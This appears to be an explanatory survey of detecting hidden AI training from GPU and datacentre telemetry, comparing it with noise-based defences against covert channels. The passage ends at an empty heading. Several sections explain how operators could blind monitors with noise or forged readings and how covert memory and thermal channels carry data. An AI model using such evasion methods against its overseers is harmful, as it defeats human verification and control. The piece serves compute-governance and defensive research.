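# Detecting unauthorised AI training or inference from hardware telemetry, and whether added noise defeats it

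## Why monitor what AI chips are running, and with what measurements

Workload monitoring means inferring what kind of computation a machine is doing from measurements of its activity, without reading the code or the data. These measurements, called telemetry, include memory use, utilisation, temperature and electrical power. Cloud companies have long collected telemetry to bill customers and catch failing machines. In the last few years, researchers in AI governance have proposed also using it to check whether someone who controls many AI chips is secretly training or running a model in breach of a law or treaty.

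Suppose a company has a hall of 1,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation) and has told a regulator that they serve a chatbot. The company is allowed to do this, but training a new model requires a permit it doesn't have. The regulator suspects that at night, when few people are chatting, the company uses half the chips to train a successor. An inspector walking through the hall would learn almost nothing, because the racks look the same either way, and the company refuses to hand over its code or its users' conversations. The regulator can still ask whether the power, heat and memory use fit the workload the company declared.

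A company that wants to hide what its chips are running could try to obscure those measurements, most obviously by adding noise. Noise has worked well against covert channels, in which two programs communicate secretly by varying and observing a shared resource. Whether it would work as well against a workload monitor depends on what the monitor measures and how training differs physically from running a finished model.

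### Training and inference as physical activities

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a chip combines with numbers representing pieces of text. Training sets the weights, and inference uses them. In one training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model to get predictions (the forward pass) and compare them with the real text. They then work back through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjust the weights slightly (the optimiser update). A training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

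The arithmetic is easy to estimate. For a model with *N* weights, the forward pass takes about 2*N* operations per token (a word or part of a word), one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because the chip has to compute derivatives for the weights and also for the intermediate results. So, per token,

$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 2N + 4N = 6N, \qquad C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2N.$$

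Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass physically constrains anyone trying to hide training, because its extra operations switch more transistors and use more energy whatever the software looks like. This is true per token, but a verifier does not know how many tokens a chip is processing. Running inference on three tokens takes as much arithmetic as training on one. The total amount of arithmetic is therefore weak evidence of training by itself, and a detector also has to look at memory and at how the load changes over time.

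Training a model typically takes much more memory than running inference on it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights occupies 14 gigabytes during inference, plus a cache that grows with the length of the conversations. Training the same model with Adam, the most common optimiser, typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips must also hold the gradients (the results of the backward pass) and the optimiser's running averages. That comes to about 112 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results that the chips keep for the backward pass.

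Inference has two phases that load a chip very differently. The chip first processes all the prompt's tokens together, which keeps its arithmetic units busy and closely resembles the forward pass of training. It then generates the answer one token at a time, reading all the weights from memory again for each token. An NVIDIA H100 reads roughly 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so reading 14 gigabytes of weights takes about 4 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes around a hundredth of a millisecond, so a chip answering a single user spends nearly all its time reading from memory. Providers increase the share of time spent on arithmetic by generating answers for many users at once.

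Training spread over many chips also has a rhythm, called its iteration cadence, because the chips repeatedly compute, exchange results and update the weights. The load from a chatbot, by contrast, rises and falls with user demand. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) predicts that the largest training runs will stand out because they use tens of thousands of chips, compute at a fairly constant rate, have characteristic patterns of traffic between machines and generate little internet traffic.

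None of these differences is absolute. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many long answers before each update, which means much of the training is inference. Some fine-tuning methods update only a small set of added weights and need little extra memory for the optimiser. A detector that works well on ordinary training from scratch could do worse on either.

### Who wants the monitoring, and what the rules require

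Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to have high confidence that nobody is using large quantities of specialised chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules, while developers keep their models and data confidential. Later proposals share this aim. In Shavit's design, firmware on the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights, the developer keeps enough records to prove how training produced that snapshot, and governments track the chip supply so that nobody can build up an unrecorded stock. This would give much stronger evidence than a power reading, but it is also much more demanding, since the chips themselves have to record what is in their memory.

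Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies verify what large customers are doing, because these companies already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and often record power, network traffic and utilisation as well. The proposal separates classifying a workload as training or inference from estimating how much computation it has used. Heim and colleagues thought both were feasible for large workloads, but warned that classification gets harder when a customer tries to disguise the work.

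The same problem is harder for states that do not trust each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split it into checking that declared uses of AI chips are what the operator says they are, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They described six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers and national intelligence. One layer includes power meters and other analog sensors, mainly to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computation that the power readings imply. If it explains only 70%, the declaration is incomplete. They also noted that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

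*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the proposal that depends most directly on telling training from inference. In it, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligent AI, draft a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The researchers estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so clusters too small to be monitored would be of little use for a prohibited run.

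Inside the monitored facilities, owners could keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. This is a large part of what makes the agreement acceptable, but it works only if inspectors can tell that the chips are doing inference. If inspectors cannot be sure enough, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues list power, thermal and network measurements among the possible methods. To make verification easier, they also suggest connecting the chips with slow cables, because training with 2025 methods needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does. They do not expect remote monitoring to be enough for now, since current chips probably have security flaws that would let an owner bypass it. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model is not being used for forbidden work, such as research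 towards superintelligence.

Interest in checking inference first has grown since then. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes an approach in which monitors establish that chips run only permitted models, which could support a pause on all training. Lui considers it harder to check that training stays within agreed limits, and worries that researchers will put nearly all their effort into the easier task. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead want AI companies to log all their computing by type of work and publish each type's share of the total. They concede that their basic method would not withstand serious cheating without further auditing.

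Chip makers have commercial reasons to want similar information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some customers have bought large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, in breach of the company's terms of service. The paper also warns that governments could use monitoring hardware for surveillance, and that companies will fear for their trade secrets. These concerns make telemetry more appealing, because it exposes much less than a code inspection would.

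The law requires far less than these proposals would. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until its rescission in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, which take tens of thousands of top-end GPUs running for months. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three had relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

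The tracking of chips' locations has advanced in late 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November NVIDIA said it would require GPU cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, and would apply the US Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide. According to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026), the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets their owners prove the chips' identity and location to US export-control officials. NVIDIA gave no starting date. Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks on advanced chips compulsory. Officials cannot determine from a chip's identity and location whether it is training a model or answering questions in a permitted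 building.

Ansari rated workload classification as deployable today where customers cooperate, but as needing further engineering where they do not. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready for use in treaties, so a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

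### Who is hiding, and from whom

How far a verifier can trust a measurement depends on who controls the machine that produces it. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader. One is a tenant who rents computing time from a cloud company and controls only their own software. In this case the cloud company is the verifier, and it can read the GPU's counters from a layer of the system that the tenant cannot reach. However, a tenant can split a training run between several providers so that each observes only part of it.

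In the hall of 1,000 GPUs, an operator owns or runs the hardware, and the verifier is an outsider such as a regulator or a treaty inspector. The operator controls all the software and decides which jobs run when, so it could forge any reading that passes through its machines. However accurate the detector is, Rahman and Tajdari's results carry over to an operator only if some protected hardware stops it from disabling or altering the counters and from feeding invented readings to the verifier.

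### Four places to measure

The innermost measurement is host memory. GPUs sit in an ordinary computer, the host, which has its own processor and memory, and its operating system records how much memory each program uses. In a cloud, the provider can collect this figure from a layer below the tenant's software, but in a privately owned data centre the operator controls the figure. Two programs can also use host memory as a covert channel, with one varying its memory use while the other watches. Host memory is a weak signal of training because the weights, gradients and optimiser averages are mostly in the GPU's own memory, so the host's figures mainly reflect loading data and saving results.

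The GPU's own counters measure its work more directly. Rahman and Tajdari used NVML, NVIDIA's management library, to take nine readings once a second: utilisation of the processor and of the memory, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host. These readings contain no code, weights or training data. "GPU utilisation" is the share of time in which the chip was running any program, so a chip at 100% may be using all of its arithmetic units or very few. Sampling once a second also blurs any training step shorter than a second. The readings come from NVIDIA's firmware and driver, but whoever administers the host collects them and passes them on. Ansari considers existing counters the weakest basis for metering computation against an adversary, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and not to resist tampering.

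A verifier who does not trust the operator's software can measure the current supplied to the board. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did this with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire placed around a cable that detects changes in current without touching the conductor. The verifier can own the coil and the recorder, so the operator cannot access the readings through software. But the operator still decides what the chip does, and therefore what current it draws. The current also does not directly show how full the memory is or which other machines the chip is communicating with. Each coil covers one supply cable, so a hall of 1,000 GPUs would need many coils or a trustworthy way to sample the GPUs.

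The facility's power meter is the measurement point furthest from the chips. The utility or the operator usually has one already, and an inspector could install another where the supply enters the site. Total power use is hard to hide from such a meter because every chip in the building needs electricity, but the total also includes cooling, storage and everything else. A hundred GPUs drawing 700 watts each add 70 kilowatts, or 0.14% of a 50-megawatt site's load. Ansari notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and knew of no published false-alarm rates for detecting training this way.

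An evader can mislead a detector without forging any reading. Heim and colleagues thought it very difficult or impossible for a cloud customer to alter billing records, such as the number of chips and hours used. But a customer can change power, network traffic and utilisation by changing the workload, though probably with some loss of performance. The size of that loss matters as much as whether the disguise works, because a disguise that makes training ten times slower already achieves much of what a regulator wants.

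### Detection rates and false alarms

A detector divides the measurements into short stretches, called windows, and classifies each one separately. The detection rate is the share of windows containing hidden work that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of windows containing only permitted work that it flags. Researchers sometimes count whole runs instead, and those rates are not interchangeable with per-window rates.

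Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.90% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06% on workloads that nobody was trying to disguise. Suppose these rates hold for every 30-second window on one GPU, or 2,880 windows a day. If the GPU only serves the chatbot all day, the detector raises about 88 false alarms. Across 1,000 such GPUs, that is about 88,000 false alarms a day. If the operator instead uses one GPU for an hour of training, the detector flags about 119 of that hour's 120 windows and raises about 84 false alarms in the other 23 hours, so roughly four in ten alarms are false.

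No verifier would act on single windows at that rate. It could wait for a long unbroken series of alarms, but some false ones would remain because errors do not fall at random. A permitted workload that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next, so some honest customers would set off alarms for hours while others never did. If errors did fall at random, the chance of ten false alarms in a row would be 0.0306 to the tenth power, which is less than one in a trillion. Heim and colleagues feared that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

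Rahman and Tajdari's detector outputs a probability that a window contains training, and the verifier can also change the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A regulator looking for covert training might set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company that does not want to accuse its customers would set it higher and miss more training.

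## Hidden messages in memory use, and the noise that stops them

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described covert channels in 1973, and researchers have since built them out of shared caches, processor temperature, fan speed and inaudible sound.

A hospital and an advertising firm might rent accounts on the same server. If malware in the hospital's account finds a password, the operating system stops it from passing files or opening a connection to the advertising firm's account. But the malware can still change how much memory the whole machine is using, and the other account can read that total. By raising and lowering its memory use in an agreed pattern, the malware can send the password one bit at a time.

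González-Gómez, Ibarra-Campos and colleagues (2024), in *MeMoir*, built this channel, along with a detector for it and a defence that uses noise. To send a one, the sender repeatedly takes a block of memory, fills it with dummy data and releases it, in a regular rhythm. To send a zero, it waits. The receiver calculates the machine's total memory use from figures that any Linux user can read without administrator rights:

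$$M_{\text{used}} = M_{\text{total}} - M_{\text{free}} - M_{\text{buffers}} - M_{\text{cache}}.$$

Memory use also changes for reasons unrelated to the message, so the receiver relies little on its level. It filters out slow changes and applies a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. If the component at the sender's frequency exceeds a threshold, the receiver records a one; otherwise, it records a zero. The sender transmits every four bits of the message as an eight-bit packet, with one marker bit and seven bits of an error-correcting code that lets the receiver correct a single error.

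On a desktop PC, the channel carried about 6 bits per second with a bit error rate of 0.32%, measured over 337,952 bits. At that speed, a 12-character password takes about 16 seconds to send and a gigabyte would take about 40 years, so the channel threatens passwords and keys far more than large files. On a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, it carried 125 bits per second, but errors damaged 15.7% of the packets. The channel also worked from inside a virtual machine, the software barrier cloud companies use to separate tenants. It carried 5 bits per second to the host computer, with a bit error rate of 1.05%.

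### Recognising the channel

A fixed limit on memory use would not distinguish the sender from games and video players, which also take and release memory. González-Gómez and colleagues instead trained classifiers on labelled recordings of the channel and of ordinary benchmark programs. Their detector reads the machine's memory use once a millisecond and groups every 100 readings into a window, which gives ten windows a second. It scales the readings to between zero and one, and the classifier then labels the window as containing an attack or not.

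They compared four families of classifier. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings, and the best one asked at most seven. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the stored windows most similar to the new one and adopts the majority label. A support vector classifier learns a boundary between the two groups, and a neural network passes the readings through layers of simple units with adjustable weights. The most accurate version of each did as follows:

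| Classifier | Accuracy | Attack windows missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, depth 7 | 97.64% | 4.50% | 0.06% |
| Nearest neighbours, 10 neighbours | 94.85% | 9.44% | 0.0% |
| Neural network | 90.54% | 12.15% | 4.93% |
| Support vector classifier | 89.48% | 12.33% | 6.58% |

The tree is the best of these unless even a very rare false alarm is unacceptable. Neural networks did worse than both simpler methods, though González-Gómez and colleagues tried only four small networks. One of the four scored 15.99%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in its training or evaluation.

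Some of the misses probably occur because the window is short. Since the error-correcting packets double the number of bits, the PC transmits about 12.5 bits a second, or one every 80 milliseconds. A window of 100 milliseconds therefore covers little more than one bit, and if it falls on consecutive zeros, it contains no pulses. Such a window is labelled "attack" but looks like one from an idle machine. A verifier could avoid many of these misses by combining several windows before deciding.

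González-Gómez and colleagues recommend a nearest-neighbour classifier where speed matters, because they recorded 14 milliseconds for it and 581 for the decision tree. These look more like training times than classification times. A tree of depth seven needs only seven comparisons to classify a window, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier does almost no work in training and most of it when classifying. If so, the tree is also the better choice for a detector that has to work in real time.

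The false-alarm rate is harder to trust than the ranking. The dataset holds 848,750 readings of ordinary activity, taken one per millisecond, which amounts to about 14 minutes, or 8,487 windows. Five false alarms in those windows would give a rate of 0.06%. A detector on a real server would also have to handle backups, database maintenance and thousands of other programs, and González-Gómez and colleagues did not report a test on programs left out of training.

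Attacks make up half of the dataset, whereas a real machine might go months without one. Even if the 0.06% false-alarm rate held, the detector would raise about 520 a day.

The dataset also lacks channels that work differently. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025), which concerns malicious circuits in radio chips, warns that a neural network trained on known covert channels becomes unreliable when the attacker uses one missing from its training data.

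### Noise at the right frequency

Many legitimate programs need to read the machine's memory use, so blocking access to that figure would disrupt them. González-Gómez and colleagues considered noise as a defence instead, and first checked whether ordinary activity already supplied enough of it. They ran the channel alongside a cache benchmark, high-definition video and the game *Left 4 Dead 2*. The average bit error rate was 0.64%, and the worst run, with 4K video, reached 2.68%. These programs use a lot of memory, but the receiver detects only pulses at the sender's frequency and can correct occasional errors.

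Ordinary activity does more damage to some other channels. *RogueRFM* (2025) describes one that depends on precise timing in a computer's memory chips. Background programs reduced its accuracy to 85% on average when they ran on one processor core, and to 83% on two. Some programs reduced it to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Heavy memory use had put the sender and receiver out of step, so every bit after that was unreliable. When the sender and receiver realigned regularly, average accuracy with two noisy cores rose to 90%.

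The defence in MeMoir is a program that imitates the sender by taking and releasing memory at the channel's frequency. This requires that a detector has already found the channel and that the defender knows the frequency or can estimate it from a few seconds of readings. The malware keeps running, but the program adds pulses in the gaps that represent zeros. A receiver that finds a pulse in every position reads every bit as a one, so it gets half the bits wrong in a message with equal numbers of ones and zeros.

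The bit error rate rose to 53.21% on the PC and 46.03% on the Raspberry Pi, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even after error correction, 97.58% of packets on the PC and all packets on the Pi contained errors. Heavy but unrelated activity had barely disturbed the same channel, so the noise worked mainly because of the frequency chosen.

The noise takes a fair amount of power. On the PC, running the defence raised the processor cores' power from 4.77 watts at idle to 31.28 watts, more than six times as much, and memory power from 0.47 to 1.00 watt. González-Gómez and colleagues consider this a low overhead because their benchmark programs drew 33.18 watts on average, but those programs were doing work the user wanted.

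This gives defenders a good reason to wait for a detector to find a channel before acting. *TurboCC* (2020), which describes a channel that works through changes in a processor's clock speed, had already considered waking extra cores at random to mask the sender. The defender would need to wake at least as many cores as the sender controls. Because this and the other available defences use energy or reduce performance, *TurboCC* recommends using them only when a detector has found a channel.

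### Noise against heat

Most of the research on jamming these channels concerns heat. In a thermal covert channel, the sender signals a 1 by running heavy computation to warm a processor core, and a 0 by letting the core idle. The receiver reads a temperature sensor on the same core or a nearby one. Cores heat and cool slowly, so these channels usually carry only a few bits per second.

Rahimi, Singh and Wang (2022), in *Selective Noise Based Power-Efficient and Effective Countermeasure against Thermal Covert Channel Attacks*, tried to save power by adding noise only at chosen moments. Their defence first scans each core for the frequencies of a covert channel, and in simulations it located the cores involved about 97% of the time. It then monitors the core's temperature after each 1 is sent. If the core starts to cool, the defence adds computation to keep it warm, so the receiver doesn't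 detect the temperature drop that would signal a 0.

The paper reports a bit error rate of 94%, but a receiver that got 94% of the bits wrong could flip every bit and get 94% right. A defender should want an error rate near 50%, where flipping gains nothing. The 94% may actually be a *packet* error rate. For an older jamming method, the paper's text gives a packet error rate of 85%, but its results table lists the same 85% as a bit error rate. The 94% still suggests that few packets arrived intact, but it doesn't show that selective noise works better than a method that brings the bit error rate close to 50%.

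The saving was also small. Average power was 22.81 watts with selective noise and 23.75 watts with noise at every 1 in the message, but the paper lists a lower figure, 22.27 watts, for the older jamming method. Rahimi, Singh and Wang acknowledge that their defence struggles when a message contains several 1s in a row, and that the detector it depends on misses slow channels, whose frequencies overlap with those of ordinary programs.

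Three years later, *Detection and defence against thermal and timing covert channel attacks* (Rahimi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to senders that use heat and execution time together. Its simulated detector identified the right cores in 95.5% to 97% of cases. The reported bit error rates under selective noise were 93% to 95%, which present the same problem of interpretation. Against separate thermal and timing channels, the noise raised average power from 30 to 33.50 watts, whereas changing the fan speed or the processor's voltage and clock speed lowered average power. Rahimi and colleagues propose noise mainly for defenders without the administrator rights that those other defences require.

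Adding noise is less practical on a GPU. *The First Concept and Real-world Deployment of a GPU-based Thermal Covert Channel* (González-Gómez, Cordero-Zuñiga and colleagues, 2023) describes sending messages between programs by heating and cooling a graphics chip. Gonzalez Gomez's 2024 dissertation, *Efficient Cross-layer Security against Advanced Threats in Emerging Computing Systems*, includes this work and reports that the channel reached 1.38 bits per second on a PC and 8.75 on a small embedded computer. A GPU typically has one temperature sensor for hundreds or thousands of small cores, so a defender has to heat much of the chip to disturb the reading. That noise competes with every other program on the GPU for computing time.

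The main alternative, repeatedly lowering the chip's clock speed, also had a large overhead. At the setting recommended for ordinary processors, benchmark programs took more than 25% longer on the PC and more than three times as long on the embedded computer.

### Does noise also blind the detector?

González-Gómez and colleagues didn't test MeMoir's detector while its noise was running. In their design the noise starts only after the detector raises an alarm, so detection under noise matters only when the defender wants to know whether the attack has stopped. The noise consists of pulses modelled on the sender's own, so the detector would probably flag them as an attack too. That would make it hard to tell when the sender had stopped, but it wouldn't hide an attack from the detector. The two studies of selective noise didn't measure detection under noise either.

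Better evidence exists on senders who disguise their own signals. In *Combating Stealthy Thermal Covert Channel Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a thermal channel designed to resemble noise. The sender multiplies its message by a pseudo-random sequence, which spreads the signal over many frequencies so that it is weak at each one. An older detector, which looked for a strong peak at a single frequency, found fewer than 5% of these channels. The receiver could still read the message because it knew which frequency to monitor.

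Wang and colleagues recovered most of the lost detections with a very simple filter. It replaces each temperature reading *x*(*n*) with the change since the previous reading:

$$y(n) = x(n) - x(n-1), \qquad |H(f)| = 2\left|\sin\frac{\pi f}{f_s}\right|.$$

Here |*H*(*f*)| is the factor by which the filter multiplies a component of frequency *f*, and *f<sub>s</sub>* is the number of readings per second. At 1,000 readings per second, the filter passes a slow drift at 5 hertz about one-sixth as strongly as a signal at 30 hertz. Most of the natural thermal noise is slow, so the filter suppresses the noise much more than it does the message. Detection rose to between 85% and 89% in simulations and on a real desktop computer.

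But the new detector also raised many false alarms. At the best threshold, it caught 92% of the channels and raised a false alarm in 16% of the ordinary cases, which made it 88% accurate in a test where half of the cases contained the channel. With a check every two seconds, a defender who acted on each alarm would frequently jam harmless programs.

In this experiment, the disguise also protected the message from jamming, because it hid the frequency the defender needed to target. With the older detector, which usually missed the disguised channel, the bit error rate under jamming was only 18.9%. With the new detector, the defender could find the frequency and aim the noise at it, and the error rate rose to nearly 50%.

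A sender can also hide by transmitting only some of the time. Gonzalez-Gomez, Sikal and colleagues (2023), in *Smart Detection of Obfuscated Thermal Covert Channel Attacks in Many-core Processors*, studied a thermal channel that transmits for a quarter of the time and does ordinary computation for the rest. This cut its speed from 20 to 5 bits per second. In simulations reported in Gonzalez Gomez's dissertation, a neural network that examined the frequencies in two-second windows had performed well on earlier channels, but its accuracy fell to about 18% on this one because the ordinary computation in each window masked the rhythm of the message.

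Gonzalez Gomez then trained a small network directly on the sequence of measurements, in windows of a tenth of a second. The measurements were the number of instructions each core completed, which reveals the sender's activity more directly than temperature does. Many of these windows fall entirely within a burst of transmission, where the old rhythm is still visible. When trained only on ordinary programs and conventional thermal channels, the network was 95.73% accurate on the part-time channel. Adding another kind of disguised channel to the training raised this to 97.5%, and adding examples of the part-time channel itself raised it to 99%. With those same examples, the frequency-based network reached only 80.7%.

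These figures may overstate the gap between the two detectors. Every two-second window contains some transmission, but about three-quarters of the short windows contain none. If those were labelled "no attack", much of the new network's score came from recognising ordinary work, and a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 75%. Gonzalez Gomez does not report separate detection and false-alarm rates for these tests.

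A simple disguise may be enough. Dhananjay, Pavlidis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Enhanced Detection of Thermal Covert Channel Attacks in Multicore Processors* that existing detectors fail when the sender uses programs that draw little power. They proposed looking for transitions in the processor's workload to fix this.

Work on radio chips also suggests that detecting a hidden signal depends heavily on the choice of detector. *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures* (2026) reports that noise, distortion along the radio path and small manufacturing differences make it extremely hard for a support vector classifier to separate a hidden signal from the legitimate transmission. A convolutional neural network, which learns local patterns in the data, was more than 99% accurate at the noise levels relevant to the application.

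## Why noise can break a message without hiding a workload

In the memory channel, the defender adds the noise, and the malware's partner has to read a message despite it. A company that wants to hide training adds the noise itself, and a regulator or cloud provider has to detect the training despite it. The two observers also need very different amounts of information.

| | Covert channel | Workload monitoring |
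|---|---|---|
| Who adds the noise | The defender of the machine | The operator or tenant hiding the work |
| Who observes | The receiving program | The verifier |
| What the observer must recover | Every bit of the message, in order | One answer: hidden training or none |
| How long the observer has | A fraction of a second per bit | As long as the run lasts, often weeks |
| When the noise has succeeded | The bit error rate is about 50% | The detection rate is no higher than the false-alarm rate |

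### How much of a message gets through

Suppose noise flips each transmitted bit independently with probability *p*. The channel's capacity is the largest number of message bits that a sender can reliably deliver per transmitted bit, using the best possible error-correcting code:

$$C = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy *H*(*p*) measures how uncertain the receiver still is about each bit after reading it. With no errors, *H* is zero and each transmitted bit carries one bit of the message. At an error rate of 50%, *H* is one and the capacity is zero, so no code can get the message through.

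On the PC, MeMoir's channel had a bit error rate of 0.32% before the defence started, which gives a capacity of 0.97 bits per transmitted bit. The defence raised the error rate to 53.21%, which cut the capacity to about 0.003. At the PC's rate of roughly 12.5 transmitted bits a second, even the best possible code would need about 8 seconds to deliver a 12-character password without the defence (half the time MeMoir's own code takes) and about 43 minutes with it.

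Even this may overstate how much the sender can communicate, because the formula assumes that ones and zeros are equally likely to flip. If MeMoir's noise makes the receiver read every bit as a one, a message with 53.21% zeros would produce the 53.21% error rate, and the received bits would contain no information. González-Gómez and colleagues did not report separate error rates for ones and zeros, so their results fit either explanation.

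A channel that carries three thousandths of a bit per reading is a very poor way to steal a password, but a verifier needs only one yes-or-no answer, and several thousand such readings could be more than enough to get it. An operator who relies on noise therefore has to reduce the information in each reading much further than MeMoir's defender does.

### Choosing between two hypotheses

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, treat monitoring as a statistical test. Under the first hypothesis, a facility runs the inference it declared. Under the second, it has replaced that inference with a training run. The verifier can raise a false alarm, with probability α, or miss the training, with probability β. For the best possible test,

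$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - TV(P_0, P_1),$$

where *P*<sub>0</sub> and *P*<sub>1</sub> are the probability distributions of the measurements under the two hypotheses. *TV*, the total variation distance, runs from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions that never overlap. If they are identical, the two error probabilities add up to one, and the verifier could do equally well by ignoring the meter and raising alarms at random.

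Watching for longer usually makes the distributions with and without training overlap less. Suppose the verifier calculates one score for each time window, such as the strength of a training-like rhythm. Suppose also that training raises the average score by *d* standard deviations and that the windows are independent. The average of *n* scores then has a standard deviation 1/√*n* times that of a single score.

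To limit false alarms to α, the verifier sets its threshold *z*<sub>α</sub>/√*n* above the honest average, where *z*<sub>α</sub> is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability α. To limit misses to β, the average under training has to lie another *z*<sub>β</sub>/√*n* above the threshold. Setting *d* equal to the sum of these distances gives

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{d}\right)^2.$$

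If *d* = 0.1, training shifts the score by a tenth of its usual variation. A single window is then almost worthless, because a threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would catch only 0.14% of training windows. For 0.1% false alarms and 95% detection over the whole observation, the two *z* values are 3.09 and 1.645, and the verifier needs about 2,240 windows, or 7.8 days at five minutes each.

If the operator doubles the standard deviation of the noise, *d* falls to 0.05 and the verifier needs four times as long, or 31 days. If the operator makes it ten times as large instead, the verifier needs more than two years, by which time the training run would probably have finished. Noise can therefore defeat detection if the operator can add enough of it, but adding it uses electricity or chip time, or slows training.

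The verifier can also shorten the wait by measuring many chips. A hundred GPUs with independent noise would supply 2,240 windows in about two hours. However, an operator who controls the whole hall could make the noise rise and fall on all of them together. Measuring a hundred GPUs would then give the verifier little more information than measuring one.

Windows from a single chip are rarely independent either. In simulations of day-long training runs, Kimpson, Baker and Graham kept each run's rhythm and background activity fixed all day, so its five-minute windows resembled one another. If each score has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further window, nine windows provide about as much evidence as one independent window, and the 7.8 days become 70.

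### The square-root law

The best-known limit on hiding in noise comes from radio. Encryption hides a message's contents, but an eavesdropper can still notice that someone is transmitting. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) examines how much a sender can transmit to a receiver while an eavesdropper remains unsure whether the sender is transmitting.

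Over *n* uses of the channel, Alice can covertly send Bob a number of bits proportional to √*n*. If she tries to send more than that as *n* grows, either Willie almost certainly detects her or Bob can't decode the message reliably.

The result follows from how evidence accumulates. Willie's readings have variance σ² when Alice is silent and σ² + *P* when she transmits with power *P*. For small *P*, each reading gives him evidence of about *P*²/4σ⁴, measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The evidence from *n* readings adds up, which limits the total variation distance to

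$$TV \le \frac{P}{2\sigma^2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}.$$

To keep this below a fixed level, Alice has to make her power *P* proportional to 1/√*n*. The number of bits Bob receives per use is proportional to *P*, so his total over *n* uses is proportional to *n* × 1/√*n* = √*n*.

For example, suppose Alice wants Willie's two error probabilities to add up to at least 0.9, and Bob's channel is as noisy as Willie's. Over a million uses, she can transmit at about 0.03% of the noise power, which delivers roughly 200 bits. Over 100 million uses, she can send about 2,000 bits, which is only ten times as much in a hundred times as many uses.

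Willie can enforce this limit without sophisticated equipment. Bash and colleagues proved that averaging the power of his readings is enough. When Alice is silent, that average fluctuates by about σ²√(2/*n*), which shrinks as *n* grows, so any constant transmission eventually stands out.

The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one reading to the next, that Willie only listens, and that Alice and Bob share a secret codebook. It also assumes that Willie's noise has constant power and that he knows what his readings look like when Alice is silent. Finally, it assumes that Alice knows a minimum level for Willie's noise; if she doesn't, she has to send somewhat less.

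Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* (2023) shows that the law holds, with the same constant, when Gaussian noise is correlated over time. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) extends it to a broad class of channels with discrete signals. It also notes that Alice can't keep reusing her code, because every repetition makes detection more likely. The limit therefore covers everything she sends while Willie is watching.

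*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case chosen to favour Willie. He knows the communication protocol, the timing and the calibration of his equipment, and he subtracts his best estimate of all the legitimate traffic before looking for Alice. She can hide only in what remains, which is the noise of his receiver plus the error in his estimate. The square-root law still holds, and the number of bits she can send is proportional to the variance of this remainder. A verifier with good recordings of the declared work could similarly subtract the expected load, leaving less variation to hide in.

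### From messages to computation

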